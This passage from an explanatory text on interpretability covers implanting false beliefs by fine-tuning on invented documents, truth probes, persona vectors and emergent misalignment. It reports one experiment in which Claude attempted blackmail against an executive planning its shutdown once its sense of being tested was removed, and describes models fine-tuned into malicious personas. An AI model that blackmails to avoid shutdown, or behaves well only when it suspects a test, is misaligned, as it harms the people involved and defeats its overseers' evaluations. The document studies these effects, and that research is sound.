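- training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Then they looked for three signs of belief. The first was whether the model used the fact where it was only indirectly relevant. For example, a model that believes bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the actual 350°F, should write code for a smart oven accordingly and allow for extra wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was whether the belief survived pressure. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The third was whether the model's activations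 for the false claim resembled those for things it had learned normally.

Prompted models used the false facts readily but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything, and often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others. The comparison may be a little unfair to AlphaEdit, because it takes single statements and Slocum and colleagues had to cut each story into pieces to use it. Training on documents worked best. Models trained this way used most of the false facts in new tasks and defended them in argument, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. In a separate test on a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect on six implanted beliefs.

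The exceptions were mostly absurd claims. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A dispositionalist could say the model partly believed the law.

Comparing activations gave a mixed result. Ordinary probes, small classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones, mostly classified the implanted claims as true, both in prompted models and in models trained on documents. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to catch the false ones, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. These probes caught most of the false facts implanted with documents, but missed all those about events after the model's original training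 data and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The researchers point out that a probe may be detecting something odd about the invented documents, so its ability to pick out an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it.

Training can also make a model more likely to believe facts stated in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on 200 to 500 invented documents per fact, each preceded by instructions stating that fact. Afterwards, stating a fact in the instructions was more effective at making the model believe it than it had been with the original model. The model still dropped the belief when challenged repeatedly, whereas beliefs from training on documents alone persisted.

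Slocum and colleagues compared three methods for changing what a model believes. AlphaEdit, which targets particular weights, was the least successful. The most successful method trained the model on many different documents, without trying to locate the belief or choosing which weights to change.

### The case for localization

A defender of localization can accept nearly all of this by giving up the claim that each fact has its own layer. Averaged over many facts, tracing and editing point to the same region. Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best when applied at the last token of the subject's name, and that its edits carried over to rephrased prompts best around layer 18, within the region that tracing had picked out. Edits at other tokens carried over badly or also affected other subjects. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of the feed-forward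 blocks at that token. The three layers for the Eiffel Tower, 12, 16 and 20, are in the first half of a 48-layer model. Knowing this, a researcher can search a small part of the network instead of all of it.

The defender can also point out that Meng and colleagues' theory predicts successful edits in many layers. If any middle layer could store any fact, then an edit to any middle layer should work, even if the original fact is stored in one particular layer. This reply doesn't explain why ROME also worked in GPT-J at layers 21 and 25, well past the middle.

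The evidence from knowledge neurons is also weaker than it first appears. Chen and colleagues looked for single units and set their weights to zero. As in the four-weight memory, that damages every fact that shares those weights. If the network stores facts as overlapping patterns, we should expect damage to unrelated facts, so the damage they found doesn't show that a fact has no pattern of its own. Different phrasings of a fact might even use different units while drawing on the same pattern.

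To support this claim, the defender needs to find the pattern. Subtracting it should stop the model from saying, in any wording, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and from planning trips on that assumption, without changing where the model places the Louvre. ROME doesn't do this, because it calculates what to add to get a new answer without identifying which weights produced the old one. In the four-weight memory, we could subtract the right grid only because we had chosen the keys ourselves.

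## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers who try to read a model's beliefs mostly use probes, for example to predict from the model's activations whether a statement it has just processed is true. A reliable probe might reveal what a model believes even when its output differs.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Norway". They run the model on each one and record the activations $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token. A linear probe then computes

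$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe never receives the statement itself. It learns only the direction $w$ and the number $b$, which training adjusts to make

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

as small as possible. Here $y_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and confident mistakes add most to the total.

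Suppose a probe for "this text is about Paris" in the toy model with two units has learned $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -2.5$. The English text about Paris, with activations $(3, 4)$, scores $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.92. The French text about cheese, with activations $(4, -3)$, scores $0 - 2.5 = -2.5$, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.08.

Researchers have to test a probe on statements it was not trained on, because success on the training statements means very little. If the activations have 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,097 training statements perfectly, even if their labels are random.

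Success on new statements is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the label can be computed from the activations. Suppose two entries of $h$ are always equal and the later layers respond only to the first. A probe that relies on the second will be as accurate as one that relies on the first, yet changing the second entry will never change the model's answer. As with the features of a sparse autoencoder, only an intervention can show whether the model uses what a probe decodes.

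### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over the discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello has far too many positions for it to have memorised them all.

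Li's team trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with an extra layer, which are not limited to a single direction, were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, while linear probes were wrong about roughly 20 per cent. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a complicated way.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes now worked almost perfectly. A disc's colour is $c = o \times m$, where $c$ is 1 for black and $-1$ for white, $o$ is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and $m$ is 1 if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is.

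| About to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black ($m=1$) | Player about to move ($o=1$) | Black |
| White ($m=-1$) | Opponent ($o=-1$) | Black |
| Black ($m=1$) | Opponent ($o=-1$) | White |
| White ($m=-1$) | Player about to move ($o=1$) | White |

If the network has one direction for $o$ and another for $m$, a linear probe can read the owner directly. For colour, it must use a score $w_1 o + w_2 m + b$ that is positive in the two black rows and negative in the two white ones. But the scores in the black rows add up to $2b$, and so do the scores in the white rows. Since $2b$ can't be both positive and negative, every linear probe for colour gets at least one row wrong. A probe with an extra layer succeeds because it can multiply $o$ and $m$ itself.

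So one can calculate the colour of each disc from the activations, but reading "mine" and "theirs" from them takes almost no calculation. Researchers who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have decided that the network had no orderly representation of the board. Friedman and Duede (2026) use this case in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* to warn that researchers can easily project their own concepts onto a network. Similarly, a failed probe for belief may mean that the model lacks the state we were looking for, or that we sorted the examples by the wrong concept.

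Interventions helped to show that the network uses its representation of the board. Li's team altered the activations until the probes decoded a board with one disc changed. Othello-GPT then favoured moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach it. Nanda's team got similar results just by moving the activations along the "mine" and "theirs" directions. In 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard reported that several other language models trained on Othello moves also learned to represent the board, so the result doesn't depend on one network.

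Friedman and Duede describe these experiments as evidence for a direction that represents truth. This seems to be a mistake, because the probes recover what is on a square, not whether a claim is true. The difference hardly matters in Othello-GPT, which has no fictional boards to describe and no one to deceive. But a language model also represents claims that it doesn't take to be true, so to read its beliefs, researchers need a way to tell those claims from the ones it does take to be true.

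### The search for a truth direction

Most of the influential work on reading beliefs from activations dates from before 2025 and studied models that are now old. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, and the probes distinguished the two with high accuracy. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly".

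Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the probes on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recounts this result and adds that the probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences. A probe might learn from the original statements whether the things they mention are associated, and "Paris" and "capital of France" are just as closely associated in a sentence that denies the connection.

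Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark subtracted a model's average activations for false statements from its average for true ones to get a direction. Affirmative statements about cities gave a different direction from negated statements. But in larger models, directions found with one set of statements often separated true from false statements in other sets, and shifting activations along them could make a model label a true statement false.

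In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that these models have two relevant directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Then, roughly,

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated.

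This explains how a probe can fail on negations. If its training statements are all affirmative, the difference between true and false lies along $t_G + t_P$. For a negated statement, the difference lies along $t_G - t_P$. The probe's score for a negated statement then depends on

$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\,\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right).$$

If the two directions have equal lengths, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe find $t_G$.

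The product $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", the general direction should mark the sentence as false, while the other direction should indicate that the tower is in Paris. Both fit the same belief about the tower, so even a researcher who understood this layer completely would have two directions to choose from.

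More recent results conflict on how far truth directions generalise. Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that not every model has a consistent truth direction, but that more capable models tend to, especially where negation is involved. Their probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. In the same year, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, by Waïss Azizian and colleagues, reported that probes predicting whether a model's own answer is correct had little in common when trained on different tasks, and transferred badly between them. These results could both be right, because judging whether someone else's short statement is true may be a different task from detecting an error in one's own answer to a maths problem.

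### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They accept that many theories of belief, including interpretationism, don't require such a representation, but they still look inside the model because its behaviour gives so little evidence.

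Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know, since true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Probes meet this condition for simple, settled facts. But other properties, such as being "true and easy to check online", match truth on every statement researchers can safely label. Statements that might distinguish these properties from truth, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", have no agreed label. The implanted falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues studied help a little, because ordinary probes mostly classified them as true. This suggests the probes were tracking what the models had learned rather than the facts, as a measure of belief should.

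To be coherent, the representation should give consistent results when someone negates a sentence, rephrases it or joins it to another with "and". In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find beliefs from consistency alone, without labels, but their method also proved unreliable on negated sentences. Consistency is also not enough to identify beliefs, because a careful novel in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can be as consistent as an encyclopaedia. The early probes failed the coherence condition, but the later results suggest that capable models come much closer to meeting it.

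A uniform representation works the same way for cities, numbers and people, so a probe trained on one subject can reveal beliefs about another. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein read Marks and Tegmark's results as weak evidence against uniformity, but Bao and Azizian disagree with each other, so the question is still open. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that uniformity is partly about what is useful to researchers. For example, probes for sentences with more "ands" and "ors" work better at later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count the representation as uniform if a theory predicted which layer to examine for each sentence. A belief could then have a definite location only relative to the sentence used to elicit it.

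The last condition, use, has the least support so far. It requires the model to draw on the representation as it would on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence of this, but only for a model asked to label statements true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a broader test, in which researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether the model starts recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain. The equivalent test for the Eiffel Tower would push "the tower is in Paris" towards false and check whether the model stops booking hotels in Paris.

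### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. For example, a defence lawyer may plan a trial on the assumption that her client is innocent even though she believes he is guilty.

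Suppose Ana asks the model to plan her trip on the assumption that the Eiffel Tower will be open on Sunday. A probe might well score "the tower will be open on Sunday" as true while the model writes the plan. But the model may have accepted this without believing it. On Friedman and Duede's account, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. To tell the two apart, a researcher could raise the stakes without changing the evidence. For example, Ana could add that she plans to propose at the top and has only one day in Paris. If the model had merely accepted that the tower would be open, it should now tell her to check.

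They therefore want researchers to start by observing a model's behaviour while varying the prompts, the tools, the earlier conversation and the model's training or instructions. They cite a case from neuroscience in which behaviour showed researchers what to look for inside an animal. Researchers had studied how certain fish respond to electrical signals that cover a wide area. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce narrow signals. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the fish that they would otherwise have missed.

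Friedman and Duede cite an experiment on language models by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The models gave opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and made related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede argue that anyone deploying a model needs to know about such shifts, whether or not the opinions were beliefs.

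Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a model believes either. When the stakes rise and the model tells Ana to check the opening hours, it may never have believed that the tower would be open, or it may have believed this all along and become more careful because a mistake would matter more. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly point out that true beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them, but the two will behave very differently. Friedman and Duede grant that behaviour can fail to match belief.

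Their objection works best against a probe reading from a single context. Researchers could take readings in all the contexts that need to be varied, although Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research project in itself. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition also requires evidence about behaviour, so the two sides are closer than the title of Friedman and Duede's paper suggests.

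A model's activations can help explain why it behaved as it did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given emails revealing an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but this behaviour alone didn't show whether it refrained on principle or because it believed the situation was a test. The researchers then removed directions associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. The share of runs in which it called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The removal may have disturbed more than one belief, and the model still refused in most runs, often giving ethical reasons. But recognising the test seems to have contributed to the original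 refusals.

### Where reportable content is held

The directions in that experiment came from a new method, the Jacobian lens, which needs no labelled statements. It measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later. For layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

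averaging over a thousand texts, over positions $t$, and over the same and later positions $t'$. The matrix $J_\ell$ converts a change at layer $\ell$ into its average effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns the result into scores for words. This gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, the one that on average makes the model more disposed to say it.

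Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They claim that it holds what the model can report and reason with flexibly. The claim about reporting is nearly true by construction, unlike the claim about reasoning, because they chose the directions for their effect on words.

When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time. Replacing "France" with "China" could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all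 at once. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.

They also split the model's overall representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, which had only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among its five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the part outside. An ordinary probe could therefore rely on the part outside the J-space and miss the part the model uses to report what it is thinking of.

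This is a fairly precise claim about location. The J-space has its special role from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, but it does not occupy particular units. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that its directions run through the same units that carry everything else (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The collection also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, which matters because Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's models.

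Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the lens. The basic version covers only concepts that a single token can name, and they can't make sense of some of its readings. They don't know whether the early layers really lack reportable content or whether the lens fails there. The lens also produces a list of words without showing how they relate. If "tower", "Paris" and "Rome" are all active, readers can't tell from the list which city the model puts the tower in. An active word also doesn't have to reflect a belief. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" became active.

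Their most interesting result for beliefs concerns a passage in Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active whatever task the model was given with the passage. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. They replaced the direction only in the part of the prompt containing the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage. Even so, its report didn't match its behavior, much as in Schwitzgebel's example of the person who sincerely professes equality and acts otherwise. A researcher who wants to locate the model's belief that the passage is in Spanish would first have to decide whether to look for what determines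 its answers about the language or what determines the language it continues in.

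## Finding values, goals and character traits in a model

To trace a fact, researchers damage the model's processing of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and look for activations that restore the right answer. This method is harder to apply to values, because a question like "Should I tell my sister that her novel is dull?" has no single right answer, and honest models could answer it in many ways. One answer also isn't enough to identify a value. A model that declines to write a false job reference may value honesty, or training may have taught it to avoid anything that could lead to a lawsuit. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at the model's choices in other situations.

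Probing for goals raises a related difficulty. Researchers can train a probe for truth because they can look up which statements are true. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals, since researchers would need independent information about a system's goals before they could label any examples.

Even a clear label can mislead about whether a feature represents a concept or marks a trait. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled one of the features "sycophancy". Chalmers notes that this feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, which makes it seem more like the mark of a trait. The model might also be using the concept, perhaps in an explicit goal of flattering the user, but he thinks the results leave this unclear. One way to test what the feature tracks would be to have the model proofread a play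 about a fawning courtier. A feature for the concept should be active throughout, while a feature for the trait should be active only if the model starts flattering the playwright.

### Levers and signs

A person's candour is a lasting tendency to speak frankly, including when sober. A few drinks can make a reserved person candid, and a blush can show an observer that someone is lying, but neither the alcohol nor the blush is the person's candour.

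Experiments on a model's values also find levers and signs. A lever is something inside the model that researchers can change to alter its behavior, and a sign is activity from which they can tell how it is disposed to behave. The value itself is the lasting disposition or, for a functionalist like Lewis, whatever realizes it. A lever need not be a sign. For example, Wang and Veitch found that editing certain single attention heads made a model truthful, although it was not easy to tell from those heads whether an answer was true.

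### Computing a trait direction

To find a direction for a trait, researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, record the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Suppose a toy model has two units. Two honest replies produce the activations $(4, 5)$ and $(6, 3)$, which average to $(5, 4)$. Two dishonest replies produce $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$, which average to $(1, 1)$. The honesty direction is then

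$$v = (5, 4) - (1, 1) = (4, 3).$$

Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. Along $u$, the honest replies score 6.2 and 6.6, and the dishonest ones score 1.2 and 1.6. A new reply with activations $(3, 1)$ scores $2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0$, which is closer to the dishonest average of 1.4 than to the honest average of 6.4. Using the score as a sign of whether a reply is honest is called monitoring.

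Steering uses the same direction as a lever. While the model is writing, researchers replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activations $(3, 1)$ become

$$(3, 1) + 0.5 \times (4, 3) = (5, 2.5),$$

and the score rises to 5.5. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way.

The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of replies. If the second unit tracks how formal a reply is, and the honest examples happened to be more formal, $v$ mixes honesty with formality, and steering along it will also make the model's replies more formal. If the later layers respond only to the first unit, adding $(0, 3)$ raises the honesty score by 1.8 without changing the reply.

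Runjin Chen and colleagues called such directions persona vectors in 2025. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure for finding a vector is automatic and needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can use the vectors to monitor a model, or subtract them to suppress a trait that later training has introduced. The textbook also describes a follow-up with ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension. Researchers could combine these vectors arithmetically to control several traits at once.

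The examples of a trait usually come from a model instructed to display it. A vector for sycophancy is therefore primarily a direction for flattering on request. The same direction may be active when a model flatters unprompted, but a model can display a trait on instruction without having it, so researchers need to check this for each trait.

### When a narrow lesson changes a model's character

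The most detailed evidence about character traits comes from models that picked up bad ones by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared when the researchers presented the same code in the training examples as material for a security course.

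Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the original model's middle layer, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving the model coherent.

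The strongest of the ten was number 10 in the ranking. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from its training text to write many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, including their other behavior.

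So the toxic persona feature can both induce misaligned behaviour and indicate it, but it is still not the misaligned disposition itself. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. This could be an early warning, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but it also means the feature can become more active without the model behaving badly. Steering with the feature also produces only some of the misaligned behaviour. It made GPT-4o recommend crimes more often but did not make it get more facts wrong, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors.

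Different training runs seem to change similar things in a model, but the details vary. The toxic persona feature became active in all of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models. Models trained on obviously bad advice also tended to activate features for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly bad advice tended to activate one for understatement. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviour as any of the models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares several models and finds that the same kinds of feature became more active in each, including sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, while features for empathetic language and for being an assistant became less active. But most of the 200 features that moved furthest in each direction had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation.

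The agreement is closer for whole directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the relevant structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad training. The model read the same text twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, its wording could not account for the difference in activations. For each of four subjects, this gave a set of four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. On a scale where identical sets score 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with $4/5120$, or about 0.0008, for random sets. Models that others had separately fine-tuned into misalignment also shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 expected by chance.

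Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations at every step. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent without the removal, and removing random directions made no difference. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it had nothing to generalise, and the result is not strong evidence that the directions carry the broad disposition. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, also made it misaligned, which is better evidence.

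He then tried to remove the disposition by editing the weights of misaligned models in three ways, but it survived all three. In the clearest case, about 97 per cent of the structure formed again inside the region the edit had cleared. The directions in the activations may therefore be a reliable place to intervene without any small set of weights being responsible for them. All of this evidence comes from one researcher and one model. His fine-tunes also failed to reproduce a basic result, because the model trained on "educational" insecure code gave at least as many misaligned answers as the one trained on plain insecure code.

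*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, as well as shifting the default assistant towards a worse one. It proposes an experiment in which the fine-tuning also preserves how the model answers questionnaires in various roles. If the assistant still turned harmful, a change of character would be enough to explain the harm. If it didn't, part of what looked like a bad character might be the loss of a clear one, in which case researchers searching for where the bad character is stored would be looking for the wrong thing.

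### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

A different approach starts from choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required them to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a number to each outcome that summarises how much the model prefers it. In their model the utility of an outcome $x$ varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $s_x^2$. To compare $x$ with another outcome $y$, they calculate the score

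$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}$$

and use the normal curve to convert it into the probability that the model chooses $x$. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 1.25, the score is $1.5/1.5 = 1$, and the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this scheme better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

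Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activations produced by its description alone. In larger models, these probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the model's choices did, so the activations are a sign of the model's preferences. But a probe could also do well by detecting how desirable people generally consider an outcome, which any model trained on enough text will represent. The model's own preferences are hard to distinguish from this general opinion because the utilities of larger models resemble one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to shared training text. As with other probes, only an intervention could show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

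A more basic worry is that a model may have no stable preferences for a probe to read. Mazeika and colleagues' most widely reported finding was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. When they gave it four options, none of them neutral, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that for every pair.

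The ten-to-one figure also depends on a calculation that can magnify small differences. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of $N$ lives with a curve $a \ln N + b$. For two countries with the same $a$ but different $b$, the rate of exchange is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}.$$

If $a$ is 0.2, a ten-to-one rate requires a gap of only 0.46 between $b_1$ and $b_2$, on a scale that runs from about $-3$ to 3. A slight preference in forced choices can therefore look like a shocking judgment if the model's utilities barely rise with the number of lives.

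Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether GPT-4o's utilities were stable, and found that they stayed strongly correlated when the questions were translated into other languages, contained typing errors, used renamed options or came after pages of software logs. This is compatible with what Khan and colleagues found, because a ranking of 500 outcomes can be stable overall even if the close comparisons in it change with the wording. The model would still prefer saving a child to receiving a parrot, however the question was worded.

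Researchers also disagree about what an inconsistent choice means. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) holds that a model whose choice flips when the options change places is responding to surface form and has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues think the model may be indifferent. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and \$3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, but it always took \$10,000 over the car and the car over \$1,000. Its consistent choices at the higher and lower amounts are good evidence that it was indifferent between the car and \$3,000, though other flips may have other explanations.

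A model's preferences can also depend on whether it reasons before choosing. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) derives utilities from the probabilities a model gives to one-word answers, and describes the result as the model's default preference before reasoning. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters and found that asking for reasons first changed some preferences considerably. A probe on the activations behind a one-word answer might therefore find a preference that changes when the model reasons first.

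### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's inconsistent choices come from several consistent rankings, one of which governs each answer. Suppose a model is deciding what matters most in feedback on a dull novel, and it follows one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

- accuracy, then kindness, then brevity;
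- kindness, then brevity, then accuracy;
- brevity, then accuracy, then kindness.

A model could follow a definite ranking every time it chooses, but switch between rankings so that it puts accuracy above kindness, kindness above brevity, and brevity above accuracy, each two times in three. A single scale fitted to these choices would give all three the same utility, which would wrongly make the model look indifferent.

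Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models repeated choices of this kind. One task was a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such patterns remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking.

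The mixture may not be one of values, though. Two of the tasks were factual, and explaining some models' answers to those also took several rankings. It took nearly five to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people, and differences in values wouldn't account for that. The model may use different rough cues for different pairs, and the same could be happening in the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models choose *as if* they had several rankings, and make no claim about mechanism. If the rankings are real, a probe trained on a model's average choices may describe a preference that never determines an answer.

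### Looking for honesty

Researchers who want to locate a model's honesty first have to separate it from other causes of honest-looking answers. The table compares a model that values honesty with two that don't. One tries to avoid legal trouble, and the other follows a written instruction not to state falsehoods.

| Request | Values honesty | Avoids legal trouble | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
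| Write a false job reference | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Tell a user that his dull poem is brilliant | Declines | Agrees | Declines |
| Mislead a user about a film by saying only true things | Declines | Agrees | Agrees |
| Write the false reference after the company deletes the instruction | Declines | Declines | Agrees |

We can't tell them apart from the job reference alone. A direction that predicts whether a model will refuse to write the reference is a sign of honesty only if it also predicts what the model does in the cases in the other rows.

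Honesty also has to be distinguished from accuracy, since a model that repeats a common mistake in good faith is honest but wrong. A direction that makes answers more accurate may affect only what the model recalls, not its willingness to say it. It may also affect which character the model plays. Wang and colleagues cite work by Joshi and others in which training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones, perhaps by moving it towards a generally truthful persona.

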